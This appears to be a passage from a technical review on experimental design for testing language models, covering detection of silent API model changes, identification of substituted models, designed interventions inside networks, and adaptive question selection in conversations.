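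The simplest test in the paper declares a change if any token appears in the reference answers but not in the new ones, or vice versa. This rule needs more than three new answers per prompt, because a prompt with an even tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. With five such prompts, the rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, and average it across prompts. For even ties and three new answers per prompt, the average is expected to be 0.25 if nothing has changed, and it equals 0.5 if the model now gives only one of the two tokens for each prompt. With five prompts, chance alone would produce 0.5 in about one check in a thousand.

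### Controlled tests

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They altered each model by fine-tuning (further training), deleting weights or adding random noise, and the changes ranged from tiny to drastic. They mixed their prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the effect of batching. Among 20,000 prompts per model, they found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or roughly 0.5% to 6%.

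The accuracy measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that uses only text output, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning on a single example.

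The comparison does not isolate the effect of prompt choice, because Model Equality Testing also uses longer answers and a different statistic. But ordinary prompts did badly at temperature zero, as the theory predicts.

The choice of prompt matters much less if the tester can see more than the text. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and compared average log-probabilities over time. On five models, this gave an AUC of 0.915 for $0.14 a year, and the best of the 16 prompts they tried did only slightly better than the worst. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) returned log-probabilities. If the tester can see only the text, border inputs help by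 making a small shift in the logits visible in it.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use Fisher information to choose what to observe rather than which prompts to send. They show that, for a single unit of a neural network and under a first-order approximation, the derivative of the output with respect to the input carries at least four times as much information about a weight as the output does. They estimate this derivative by replacing words in a prompt and comparing the answers. Processing data cannot add Fisher information, so the estimate cannot carry more than the answers it is computed from. Any gain has to come from the extra prompts or from making the information easier to use.

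### Live tests

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). They tried about 2,000 prompts on most of the endpoints where border inputs were scarce. Two of the 29 endpoints where they found none hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

The monitoring experiment used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had a border input. Chauvin and colleagues checked these once a day for 23 days and counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this criterion. One change matches a public changelog in which the provider Together AI recorded redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two others, on DeepSeek endpoints, may be related to another entry in the same changelog, but they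 occurred at other providers.

Without a complete record of the providers' changes, nobody can calculate how many the method missed or how many of the eight were false alarms. The confirmed case was a swap to another model, which is a large change, so the evidence that B3IT detects very small changes comes from the controlled tests.

Testers have to find border inputs again for each model. If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint are 2.4 times higher if both serve the same model, but only 1.07 times higher if they serve different models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester may also need a new search after each detected change. The paper's system uses a fixed set of prompts, which avoids the search but takes 800 requests per check.

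### What changed?

B3IT detects that something has changed but not what. With two tied tokens, the information matrix for the weights has rank one, because the answers depend only on how much the change favours one token over the other. Five such prompts measure at most five combinations of billions of weights, and these combinations have no particular meaning because the prompts are random and short. A tester who wanted to know whether an update had made a model more deceptive would need prompts that responded to that change and not to others. Border inputs are unsuitable for this because they respond to almost every h, which is also why they are easy to use.

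A detected change may not come from the weights. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint in December 2025, the provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Hidden instructions are another common cause. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) to five models without altering their weights. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and another text-based test did so in 53%. Comparing which of several equivalent software tools each model called reduced false alarms to 7%.

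For a tester checking whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model, hardware and system prompts are nuisance parameters. To deal with them, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that ask for obscure facts on which the genuine model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models tend to give different ones. These prompts are nearly the opposite of border inputs. Across six configurations of five models, the method detected all 60 substitutions with no false alarms in 30 controls. A provider that recognised the test prompts could still evade detection by sending them to the genuine model.

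Neither approach involves planning ahead, because each request starts afresh, as in adaptive benchmark tests. The theory behind border inputs covers only the first output token, and Chauvin and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work.

### Telling known models apart

A tester may instead want to identify which model from a known list is behind an endpoint. The unknown is then a discrete label, so the likelihood has no derivative with respect to it and Fisher information does not apply. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (Das and Gupta, 2026) uses expected information gain. After each answer, the tester updates the probability of each candidate model and can choose the next prompt with the highest expected gain. Das and Gupta do not claim that this one-step rule is optimal.

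They also consider which prompts to prepare. Finding the cheapest set that separates every pair of models by a required margin is a standard set-cover problem, in which each prompt "covers" the pairs it separates. Their guarantee on the number of answers needed is very cautious. For 94 models and a 5% error rate, it requires 1,488 answers even if every pair has a prompt that separates it perfectly.

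In practice, far fewer questions are enough. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell", using records of how often each of 94 models gave each answer. Parikh added questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raised the probability assigned to the true model. The table shows how often this method identified the exact model with each question asked twice.

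| Number of questions | Random questions | Selected questions | Gain from selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 62.0% | 23.2 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 81.1% | 13.6 |
| 15 | 80.6% | 90.7% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 87.9% | 95.8% | 7.9 |
| 25 | 92.7% | 97.1% | 4.4 |

Ten selected questions did about as well as fifteen random ones. As with adaptive benchmark tests, the advantage shrank as the test grew longer. The selection was also unstable. When Parikh selected questions separately using each half of the data, only four of the first ten matched, apparently because many questions provide similar information.

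He then tested 96 live endpoints, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, which the model's own answers and the billing records confirmed. Two of the other three mismatches remain unexplained, and the third is consistent with the claimed model running with its reasoning turned off.

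## Designed interventions inside a network

A tester who works through an API sees only text, while one who has the weights can also record every activation, change some of them partway through a computation and observe how the output changes. This gives the tester control over almost everything in the experiment, but it also changes what is unknown, and therefore what a design has to achieve.

### A known state with an unknown meaning

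A tester with open weights can see the state of a model's computation, which is a list of activations. The tester can print, save, restore and copy these into any number of new runs, whereas no experimenter can return a biological neuron to exactly the voltage and open channels it had a second ago. The tester does not know what the activations mean, including which ones carry the classification of a request as harmful and how much a refusal depends on them. This is the reverse of a POMDP, where the experimenter knows how each hidden state produces observations but cannot see which state the system is in.

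Tracking a belief over hidden states does not help here because the tester already knows the state. Planning ahead also loses its main purpose, as it does in adaptive benchmark tests, because the next run can start from a saved copy.

Repeating an intervention on the same prompt gives the same output probabilities, apart from rounding, so it adds no information about them. Randomness comes from drawing prompts from a larger population or recording sampled words. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that testers must sample prompts even when they can observe the whole model, because there are too many to try them all. If the tester reads exact probabilities, a standard error describes uncertainty about untried prompts, not about the computation on the tested ones.

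### Measuring several components at once

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, describes many kinds of intervention with one equation. The tester chooses n components, such as attention heads (the units that move information between words), and a number to read off, such as the difference between the logits of two possible answers. Each intervention pushes the components by chosen amounts. The tester records the change in the output number and divides it by the overall size of the push. Stacking the results gives

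y = Ax + w

Each row of A lists the relative pushes in one intervention. The unknown parameter x (not a hidden state here) lists each component's effect per unit of push, averaged over prompts. The residual w is the error in the linear prediction.

Suppose for the moment that w is independent normal noise with variance σ². The log-likelihood is then −‖y − Ax‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the score is Aᵀ(y − Ax)/σ². The noise has a covariance of σ² times the identity matrix, so the covariance of the score, which is the information matrix, is

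Aᵀ(σ²)A/σ⁴ = AᵀA/σ²

As in other linear models with normal noise, this matrix does not depend on the unknown x, so the tester can choose every intervention in advance.

In a constructed example, a tester has four components and four interventions. Pushing one component at a time makes A the identity matrix, so each estimate has variance σ². The alternative is to push all four every time, in these directions:

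| Intervention | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two columns agree in two rows and disagree in two, so AᵀA is four times the identity matrix and each variance falls to σ²/4. Every intervention now provides information about every component.

This comparison fixes the push on each component. If the tester instead fixes the total push, meaning the length of each row, the entries shrink to ±½. AᵀA is then the identity matrix again, and the variance returns to σ². The balanced design was more precise because its total push was larger. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the tester has to limit the change to each component or to the network as a whole.

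The gain can also disappear when the noise comes from variation in the components' effects. Suppose each component's effect varies independently from prompt to prompt with variance s², and each intervention uses a fresh prompt. Pushing one component gives a response with variance s², while pushing all four gives a response with variance 4s². The balanced design's estimates then have variance 4s²/4 = s², the same as when pushing one component at a time. The fourfold gain requires noise unrelated to the pushes, such as the noise from recording sampled words.

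Effects vary widely between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2-small, an early language model. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean effect. For a popular approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the standard error would be more than 10%.

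### Interactions and the size of a push

The linear equation has no term for interactions between components. Suppose pushing components 2 and 3 together adds 0.8 times the product of their pushes to the response, and component 4 has no effect. In the balanced design, the product of the pushes on components 2 and 3 is +1, −1, −1, +1, which is the same as the column for component 4. The estimate for component 4 therefore averages 0.8 instead of 0. Repeating the experiment shrinks the standard error but does not remove this bias, and the information matrix does not reflect it because the matrix depends only on A and σ². Pushing one component at a time avoids the bias but cannot detect the interaction.

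Running four more interventions with every sign reversed would remove the bias. Reversing the signs flips each component's own contribution but leaves the product of any two signs unchanged, so the interactions cancel out of the estimates of individual contributions from all eight runs. The tester still could not tell an interaction between components 2 and 3 from one between 1 and 4, because those products match in every run. Running all 16 combinations of signs would let the tester distinguish the interactions of all six pairs.

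In a real network, the residual also depends on the size of the push. Erramilli proves a bound with three terms:

|w| ≤ (L/2)·ε·D² + τ/ε + ν

Here ε is the overall size of the push, and D² is the average squared distance that the chosen combination moves the activations when ε = 1. L limits how sharply the output curves. The error τ is the part of the recorded change that does not cancel when the tester subtracts the unpushed run, and ν is the remaining sampling error. A larger push increases the error from curvature, while a smaller one magnifies τ because the tester divides by ε. The bound is lowest at ε = √(2τ/(L·D²)).

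With the made-up values L = 0.5, D² = 1 and τ = 0.04, the best push is 0.4 and the first two terms add up to 0.2. A push a quarter of that size, or four times that size, raises the sum to 0.425. Erramilli does not estimate these constants for a trained network, so the formula is a guide to what a tester should measure.

The bound also shows that the standard theory is incomplete for networks. In the formula AᵀA/σ², the noise does not depend on A, but in a network, changing A also changes the error. If the four components in the example correspond to perpendicular directions of equal length, pushing all four at full strength makes D² four times as large as pushing one. The variance from unrelated noise falls by a factor of four, but the bound on the curvature error rises by the same factor. If the total push is held fixed, neither the variance nor the bound changes.

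### Finding the few components that matter

Combined interventions can also reduce the number of tests needed, an advantage that does not depend on making the interventions stronger. If only k of n components have sizeable effects, roughly k·log(n/k) random combinations can be enough to find them, whereas testing components one at a time takes n interventions. Erramilli tested this on a small transformer with 32 components, four of which accounted for 98.4% of the squared effects. A method that assumes few important components needed 12 combined interventions to predict the results of new ones with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.935, while a method without that assumption needed 32 to reach 0.933. The 12 appears to exclude the separate interventions that determined how many components to keep.

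In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off many subsets of heads, measured accuracy on 100 maths problems each time, and fitted an additive model that favours few non-zero effects. In their balanced design, each head is off about equally often. The table shows how far maths accuracy fell when they switched off the five heads each method found.

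| Method | Evaluations | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, repeated after each choice | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| One head at a time, single pass | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Random subsets | 200 | 39.5 |
| Balanced subsets | 100 | 48.4 |

The saving over testing heads one at a time is large. The balanced design's advantage over a random one is less certain, because its average fall across three random seeds was 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8.

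Finding a set of heads whose removal does damage is easier than identifying each head in the set. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average a third of the top five heads from the single-pass search, and with 300 about half. Removing just two heads caused a 35-point fall, so which heads fill the rest of the list matters little and varies from run to run.

Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise. They compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions. Accuracy fell by 41.1 points with their method, using 300 evaluations, and by 41.9 points with ProxySPEX, using 500. But they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the evaluations used in its original experiments and limited its search to 96 heads, so the comparison does not show whether interactions matter.

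Designed combinations can also find interactions if there are few of them. Erramilli built an artificial response with 64 components, which gave 2,080 possible single and pair effects, of which four were real. With a column added to A for each product of two pushes, 64 to 72 combined interventions were enough to recover the real pairs, whereas testing every pair would take 2,016. Additive methods always explained less than half of the variance, however many measurements they used.

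### When to add interactions

If an additive map predicts badly, the tester must decide whether to correct it or replace it. Erramilli's *calibration dimension* is the smallest number of correction factors that brings the error on new interventions below a chosen tolerance. The tester must declare the allowed corrections beforehand. A dimension of zero means that the map meets the tolerance without correction, and a dimension of one means that multiplying every effect by the same factor is enough. If no allowed correction works, more data of the same kind will not help, and the tester needs new terms or different components.

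Gradients give the effect of an extremely small push to each component, for all components in one calculation. In the small transformer, they predicted the response to a large push with an R² of only 0.818. Correcting the predictions by one common factor raised the R² to 0.960, and estimating that factor from eight measurements still gave 0.948.

GPT-2-small needed an interaction. In the sentence "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the next word should be "Bob". Earlier research had found three groups of heads that affect this choice. Primary heads promote the correct name, backup heads do the same when the primary heads fail, and negative heads suppress names that other heads have already promoted. Removing the primary heads lowered Bob's lead over Alice by 0.463 logits, and removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than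 twice the sum. Erramilli then tested which interactions helped to predict the effect of removing 239 different subsets of heads:

| Terms in the prediction | Average error (logits) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Plus primary × backup | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Plus primary × negative | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Plus backup × negative | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Plus all three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

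The backup interaction is strong when both groups are removed, but including it improved the average prediction only slightly here, and the interaction between backup and negative heads brought no detectable improvement. An interaction improves the average prediction only if the tested subsets often trigger it, so the ranking in the table depends on the set of interventions as well as on the network.

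On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, adding interactions gave no clear improvement. Erramilli pushed the activations along eight directions that separate harmful from harmless requests and measured how the model's tendency to refuse changed. The calibrated additive map had an R² of 0.9829 on new pushes and prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise interactions raised R² to 0.9835 but increased the average error by 0.3%. The 95% interval for the change in error ran from a 3.6% increase to a 5.7% reduction, so a small benefit remains possible.

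Whether a computation has interactions can depend on how the tester divides it into components. Erramilli used Tracr, a tool that compiles known programs into transformers, to build a network that detects an A followed by a B. When the components included the finished detector, an additive map predicted its state perfectly. When they included only the detector's inputs ("the previous letter is A" and "this letter is B"), an additive map explained about half the variance, and adding the product of the two inputs made the prediction perfect again.

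### Optimal design for local explanations

*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) applies D-optimal design to a model's inputs instead of its activations. LIME, a popular method for explaining a single prediction, evaluates the model at random inputs, gives more weight to those near the input of interest, and fits a linear approximation whose slopes indicate how each feature affects the prediction locally. Many random inputs are too far away to get much weight. *Green LIME* chooses the inputs with the D-criterion, which for one feature puts them at two points, one on each side of the input of interest.

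Stadler and colleagues use a deterministic model, so all the error comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. The D-criterion instead assumes random noise and negligible curvature. Following it would also mean evaluating the same two inputs repeatedly, which would produce no new information, so they scatter the samples slightly around the two points.

A test of the method used a one-feature polynomial at 11 inputs, with ten samples per explanation and 100 runs. The designed samples' average error was between 0.02% and 21% lower at ten of the inputs, but 35% higher at the remaining one, which was on the edge of the range.

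The clearer benefit of designed samples was that the line more often sloped in the right direction. A line's correlation with a fixed curve depends only on whether the line rises or falls, so the published average correlations imply how often it sloped the wrong way. With random samples, it did so in roughly 30% of runs at the worst input and 13% at the next worst, but with designed samples it rarely if ever did.

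These results depend on a well-chosen neighbourhood. Stadler and colleagues chose it by running LIME many times, which would cancel much of the saving in practice. At some inputs, larger samples increased the error under both methods, probably because the neighbourhood was too wide for a linear model to fit.

### Several explanations for one network

The information matrix is singular when a network's weights are treated as the unknown parameter. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), this can happen in virtually any neural network architecture. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives a simple reason. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so scaling up the weight before it and scaling down the weight after it by the same factor does not change the network's output.

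For a single unit with input z and output v·max(0, u·z), the derivatives of the output with respect to u and v are equal at u = v = 1 for every z. With normal noise, the information matrix therefore has the same form as in the earlier example of ability and readiness to comply, and the data determine the product uv but not u or v individually. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), the matrix in larger networks loses rank at every choice of weights that fits the data exactly.

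This is harmless for a tester who has the weights, because u and v are in the file. It becomes a problem if the tester chooses prompts by how much total information they give about the weights. The determinant is then zero for every set of prompts, and the trace increases with sensitivity to weight changes that may be unrelated to the property of interest.

Explanations have a separate identifiability problem, even when the tester knows every weight. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated all its circuits, meaning parts of the network that could perform the task alone, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number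 of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but none of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but there is evidence of the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's words. A core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. Repeating an extraction with words of the same frequency also gave a different circuit. The same tests detected the difference in control networks that used two mechanisms.

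Some of this variety could come from too little data. In their statistical study, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and found an average overlap of 0.56 between the resulting circuits. With that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. They distinguish this instability, which better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data. Rewording the prompts changed their circuits less (an overlap of 0.80). By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different phrasings can produce substantially different circuits, and argues that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can try every phrasing.

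### Which targets make information worth maximising

An experiment can also meet every statistical standard and still measure the wrong quantity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12, and an additive map fitted the results with an R² of 0.99. Zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

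But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the lead changed by only about 1% or less. The activations were nearly constant from question to question. The answer depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Replacing the activations revealed this because the result depended on whether the neurons carried that information. A design with more Fisher information would only have measured the effect of zeroing the neurons more precisely.

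Yavuz also studied two-step reasoning questions in three models. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a related question changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two groups with no neurons in common could change the answer on its own. In such cases, no intervention design can identify a unique set of neurons responsible for the answer.

He et al. avoid this problem by starting from a claim and asking which mechanisms would make it false. Their information distance, D*, measures how well the best possible mix of interventions separates the real mechanism from the closest one that would falsify the claim. It is expressed as the average log-likelihood ratio per intervention. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to confirm the claim, with a false-alarm rate of at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D* interventions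 on average.

Whether D* is zero can depend on which parts of a network the experimenter can access. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that had identical input–output behaviour at a chosen delay. No number of behavioural tests at that delay could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

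They also tested claims about language models, such as "at most two heads are enough". A set of heads is enough if copying its activations from a second prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. If the best set succeeds with a probability μ slightly above 0.9, then

D* ≈ (μ − 0.9)² / (2 × 0.9 × 0.1)

This is half the Fisher information of a yes/no trial at p = 0.9, times the squared distance from the threshold. With α = 5%, the minimum is about 180 interventions if μ is 0.95 and about 5,200 if μ is 0.91.

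In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. They had predicted an 80% range for each number of interventions, and 89% of the actual numbers fell within their ranges. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in one model and exactly three in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. Showing that no smaller set works took many more interventions, with 100,000 to 300,000 needed to rule out every pair of heads.

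Any set that passes the threshold is enough for these claims, so the circuit need not be unique. The interventions can also be chosen without a dynamic programme. He and colleagues prove that choosing each intervention from the current estimates reaches the minimum cost as α approaches zero, much as one-step selection does in long adaptive tests.

Maximising information is sound inside a network if the tester has declared a small number of target quantities in advance and the available interventions can distinguish them. Suitable targets include the effects of eight directions on refusal and the number of attention heads needed to recall a capital city. "The circuit for deception" is not a suitable target until someone specifies which results would show that a proposed circuit is wrong.

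## When planning ahead matters in conversations and agent runs

Inside a network, a tester can restart any computation from a saved copy, so no intervention has to set up a later one. In a conversation, however, a model's reply can depend on every earlier turn, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can change files or accounts that affect its later steps. Some of these cases require planning ahead, but fewer than their resemblance to a POMDP would suggest.

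### What is hidden in a conversation

A language model with frozen weights computes each reply from the text it receives. If the tester has the full transcript and the model has no outside memory, the tester knows the state of the conversation exactly. Sampling makes the next reply random, but once it arrives it is part of the transcript. The tester does not know the parameter θ, for example how readily the model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

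*A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this kind of problem as a hidden-parameter Markov decision process. θ is fixed at the start, and the next state depends only on θ, the current state and the input. Adding the belief about θ to the state makes the problem fully observed. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) uses the same formulation and searches for a policy with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error on simulated experiments.

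Providers often conceal part of what the model receives. This creates a hidden state only if the concealed part changes and carries over from one turn to the next. The table follows from the definitions.

| Concealed part | Effect on later turns | How a tester can treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The same at every turn | An unknown constant, like a second parameter |
| Reasoning text that the provider discards after each reply | None, except through the visible reply | Extra randomness in the reply |
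| Reasoning text that stays in the model's context | Accumulates | Hidden state |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Accumulates and survives a restart | Hidden state |
| Files and accounts that an agent changes | Accumulates | Hidden state, unless the tester can inspect them |
| Routing (which of several models answers) | Depends on the provider's rule | Extra randomness if the choice is fresh each turn, hidden state if it tends to persist |

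### A turn that only prepares the next

Planning can matter even when nothing is hidden. In a constructed example, a tester has two turns per conversation. Each direct question provides 0.05 units of Fisher information about θ. A setup turn, such as a request to take on a role, provides none, but a question asked right after it provides 1 unit.

A direct question gives 0.05 units of Fisher information and a setup turn gives 0, so one-step selection picks the direct question on both turns, for a total of 0.10. Planning works backwards from the last question, which gives 1 unit after a setup turn and 0.05 otherwise, so it starts with the setup turn and collects 1 unit in total. Over 100 conversations, one-step selection collects 10 units and planning collects 100, which lowers the smallest possible standard error from 0.32 to 0.10.

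The two-parameter curve used in benchmark tests could produce numbers like these if the setup turn raised the question's discrimination from 1 to 2 and the chance of a revealing reply from about 5% to 50%.

If the tester can restart the conversation freely, however, they can treat the two turns as a single test input. They compare the script "setup, then question", worth 1, with "direct question twice", worth 0.10, so one-step selection over scripts gives the right answer. With 100 prompts there are 10,000 two-turn scripts, which is a long list, but searching it doesn't require dynamic programming.

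A fixed script falls short when the second turn should depend on the first reply. Suppose the setup turn gets one of two kinds of reply with equal probability. Question A provides 1 unit of information after the first kind and nothing after the second, and question B does the opposite. The best fixed script then provides 0.5 units on average, while a tester who reads the reply before choosing gets 1. The tester could also list every conditional plan, but with 100 prompts and two kinds of reply there are a million two-turn plans and 10¹⁴ three-turn plans. Backward recursion finds the best plan without listing them all.

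A tester who can resend an edited transcript can also keep a useful first reply and ask many different second questions from that point, or write the first reply themselves. Writing the reply can measure the wrong thing, though, because a reply the model would never have given may lead to situations that don't occur in real use.

Planning is most necessary when restarting is difficult or impossible. A service may keep data about its users from earlier sessions, and an agent may have already sent an email or spent money. Even in a sandbox, a tester who wants to restart and study the fiftieth step of an agent's run has to repeat the first 49, unless the sandbox can save and restore its state.

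### Lasting effects and short windows

Thorbergsson and Hooker's approximation, POFI, keeps only the last few observations and inputs. Its guarantees depend on the mixing assumption, under which the influence of earlier states fades. That influence may not fade in a conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first turn, a model that uses the whole conversation will still avoid recommending pecan pie forty turns later. No later turn can return the conversation to a state in which the user never mentioned the allergy, so the assumption fails, as it did for the device whose mode never changes. A policy that uses only the last two exchanges treats two conversations the same if they differ only in whether the user mentioned the allergy earlier.

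The policy may still work, but the theorems no longer bound its loss. One remedy is to add the lasting fact to the state. The tester can see whether a setup turn has occurred, so a single yes/no variable can record it, and the tester doesn't need to maintain a belief about it. This works if the tester knows which early turns matter.

One of Thorbergsson and Hooker's simulated examples, a game, is closer to a conversation than their neuron or three-state chain. The experimenter and an opponent repeatedly choose left or right. At each play, the opponent uses one of two strategies, picking at random or always playing right. The experimenter sees only the plays and wants to estimate how strongly the opponent sticks to one strategy. The opponent's choice of strategy also depends on the experimenter's last two plays, so Thorbergsson and Hooker added the experimenter's previous play to the hidden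 state.

Over 1,000 runs of 500 plays each, random play gave a standard deviation of 0.267. POFI gave 0.271 with m = 1, 0.257 with m = 2 and 0.249 with m = 3. The m = 3 result is 7% below random play, a difference of about two standard errors and equivalent to having about 15% more data. In the chain, remembering one extra observation provided nearly all of the benefit, but here the same window was no better than random play.

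### Computation is not the main obstacle

The amount of computation POFI needs depends heavily on what counts as an input and an observation. If a tester treats single tokens as both, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and m = 1, the formula given earlier puts each step of the dynamic programme at 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten years per step. A single token is also rarely a whole question or answer.

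If the tester instead chooses among 100 prompts and grades each reply yes or no, a step takes 2³ × 100² = 80,000 operations, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. With m = 3, a step still takes only 3.2 billion operations.

The programme's input is hard to obtain for a chatbot. For m = 1, the tester must supply 40,000 curves, one for each combination of the previous prompt, the next prompt and the last two grades. Each curve gives the probability of a yes as a function of θ. A few equations from biophysics provide all the equivalent curves for the neuron, but a chatbot's curves would have to be estimated from models whose θ is already known. Running 100 conversations per combination on each of five such models would take 20 million conversations. A formula with a few shared coefficients would need far less data, but it might be wrong in ways that the chosen prompts would not reveal.

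### Choosing the next question

Several groups have let a language model supply the response law. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden target with up to 20 yes/no questions. At each turn, the questioning model lists possible targets, discards those that contradict the answers so far and proposes candidate questions. The method then picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the target were known.

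The subtraction matters for vague questions, such as whether an unknown celebrity prefers one style of heavy metal to another. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing who the celebrity is hardly makes it easier, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the celebrity's identity.

The table gives average success rates across six models and three kinds of target (animals, celebrities and things), with 100 targets of each kind.

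| How the questioner chose | Average success |
|---|---|
| Highest expected information gain | 70.7% |
| Most uncertain answer, without the subtraction | 57.6% |
| Most even split of the possible targets | 55.4% |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 39.5% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions by its own judgement | 38.6% |
| Model simply asks | 30.3% |
| Highest expected information gain, without discarding contradicted targets | 26.8% |

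All seven methods are adaptive, since each questioner sees the earlier answers. The large differences come from how they use those answers. Leaving targets in the list after an answer had contradicted them removed the whole benefit of the information calculation, so an accurate belief about the target was at least as important as the rule for choosing questions.

Choudhury and colleagues did not compare one-step selection with planning, and their test gave planning few ways to improve the results. The answering model saw each question without the earlier ones, so no question could change the answer to another. A planner could help only by choosing early questions that made better later questions available.

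Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) did make the comparison in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded answers about many people or objects, then used it to predict answers about a new one. In each trial, the method chose questions from a list of 20 to predict the answers to five others. The topics were political opinions, school mathematics and the game 20 Questions. The lookahead version took the most promising next questions, simulated several turns after each and picked the one with the highest average total gain.

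Lookahead predicted the answers more accurately than one-step selection on all three topics, and both beat random questions. The advantage over random questions was much larger for answers that fewer than 30% of the population gave. In mathematics and 20 Questions, it was more than ten times as large for these answers as for all answers. A tester looking for a rare trait in a model might see a similar benefit, though the targets in this study were people and objects. No published study appears to compare planning with one-step selection for finding a hidden property of an AI model.

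Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much one-step selection can lose. If the information is submodular, meaning that asking other questions first never makes a question more valuable, the shortfall is at most 1/e, or 37%, of the best possible gain. The setup turn in the two-turn example breaks this condition because it raises the value of the next question from 0.05 to 1, and one-step selection loses 90% there. The recorded answers in their data do not change with the order of the questions, so their experiments contain no setup turns. The benefit of lookahead could therefore be larger or smaller in a real conversation.

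With a poor response law, careful selection can do worse than random selection. When Wang and colleagues used the same model without the extra training, choosing three questions by expected information gain lowered accuracy on the unusual answers by almost 15% compared with choosing at random. A tester who uses an off-the-shelf model to predict how another model will respond runs the same risk.

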